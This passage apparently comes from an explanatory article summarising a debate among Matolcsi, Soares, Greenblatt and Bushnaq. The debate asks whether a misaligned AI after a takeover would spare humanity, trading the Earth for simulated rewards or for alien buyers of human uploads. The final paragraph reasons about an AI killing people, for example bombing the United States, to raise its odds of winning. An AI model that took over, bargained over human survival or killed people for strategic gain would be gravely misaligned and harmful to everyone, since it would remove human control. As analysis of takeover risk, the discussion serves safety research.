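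Matolcsi replied that such rivals would find it hard to outbid humans, because an AI that values planets linearly won't give up more than one planet to gain one. The running example supports him. The AI's world has a weight of 0.8, so a planet of staples where the Earth used to be is worth 0.8 to the staple maker. The staple maker will therefore never offer the AI anything worth more than 0.8, however much weight its own world has. An offer of 0.8 would only make up for the paperclips the AI would lose by making staples, while the human offer is worth 2.0.

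The competition is closer if one object can serve both goals. Matolcsi mentions objects that are both paperclips and corkscrews. If the AI could make these out of the Earth, it would keep the whole 0.8 and could receive up to another 0.8 from a corkscrew maker. The human offer of 10 planets would still win, but an offer of just over 4 would now lose.

Soares thinks the most likely buyers are aliens near the AI, who could ask whether it had saved copies of its creators and offer a star in exchange. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he withdrew an objection about whether simulators could imitate real AIs closely enough, but he still thinks the scheme amounts to a sale of this kind. He expects the results to be "weird rather than nice", because some aliens would buy the copies out of kindness and others for purposes of their own. Greenblatt noted that an AI can easily copy uploads, so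 a kind buyer needn't outbid an unkind one, but this doesn't protect the copies that the unkind buyer gets. A punisher doesn't create this market, because it gives the AI no reason to keep people for sale.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, pointed out that an AI that had won could also simulate young AIs like its former self, in just enough detail to fool them. If humans win in 1% of worlds and run a million simulations in each, the AI needs about 10,000 in each of its own worlds to match the humans' total. A young AI would then be less confident that humans were simulating it.

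Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the copies. If the AI's simulations offer no reward, a copy inside one has no reason to prefer either choice. Suppose these simulations have half the total weight, the original has 0.4, and the humans' copies have 0.1. Sparing humans then gains the AI 0.1 × 10 − 0.4 = 0.6 planets, half as much as before but still positive. Counter-simulations would work better against an AI that acted on whichever situation seemed most likely instead of calculating expected gains.

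Bushnaq himself doubted that such an arms race would take place and expected something more like an ordinary negotiation. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob in a fight over a pie, they may agree to divide it roughly in proportion to their chances of winning, which gives her nearly all of it. Humanity's share would likewise be proportional to its chance of solving alignment, and Bushnaq saw no reason why that share should be enough for a billion years of survival instead of a single year.

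Greenblatt accepted the reasoning but guessed that one part in 100 million of expected resources should be enough to stop the AI from killing people. If humans succeed in 1% of worlds, they would have to give up one part in a million of what they own there. If success is rarer than one in 100 million, humans couldn't provide enough even by giving away everything they had. Soares thinks that worlds where much the same people succeed are far too rare to supply even this small share, while Matolcsi and Greenblatt think that ordinary chance events over a few years or decades could have changed the outcome much more often.

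### How much an offer can buy

One part in 100 million of the reachable universe is far more than 10 planets. The larger figure matters because an AI that spares humans may lose time as well as the Earth. Its fastest way to start expanding might be to turn the whole planet into a factory for space probes, which would make the Earth uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. That is only one part in 5 billion of what the AI could otherwise reach, but if aliens are expanding towards it, the AI might lose as much as one part in 100 million by waiting a year.

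An AI that cared about this would turn down 10 planets. Matolcsi isn't sure it would care so much, since it might want to think for a long time before launching probes that it could lose control of, and it could build its factories on Mars. If it did care, he would offer it much more than it would lose. He argues that a few people could make this offer without persuading everyone else. If the people alive today divided the universe equally, 80 of them would together own one part in 100 million of it.

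In the running example, payers with a weight of 0.2 who gave away everything they owned could buy at most a quarter of the universe of an AI with a weight of 0.8. To buy half, they would need a weight of at least one third, and at exactly one third they would have nothing left. Soares argued in 2022 that simulations can't get half the universe from an AI for less than half a universe in return, and Matolcsi agrees. Matolcsi asks for one planet because many people would gladly give up ten distant planets to save everyone on Earth, and a paperclip maximiser would give up one planet for ten. The two sides have no similar reason to trade over the rest of the universe.

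The trade therefore leaves humans with fewer planets in total. Matolcsi acknowledges that a total utilitarian would reject it, and he still considers losing everything but the Earth a huge tragedy. He hoped to get much more from an AI that wanted only to survive, but a commenter pointed out that other simulators could make the same AI the same offer, forcing humans to offer more. He agreed that this made his hope less realistic.

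An offer also does little for people while the AI is still taking over. Suppose an AI could win a billion planets, far fewer than a galaxy probably contains. If quickly killing people raised its chance of winning by one in a million, it would gain 1,000 planets on average in the world where it is the original, or 800 after weighting. Sparing everyone could earn it a reward worth only 2. Matolcsi thinks the AI wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but might well bomb the United States if that helped it win. He endorses AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate that a takeover has roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people.
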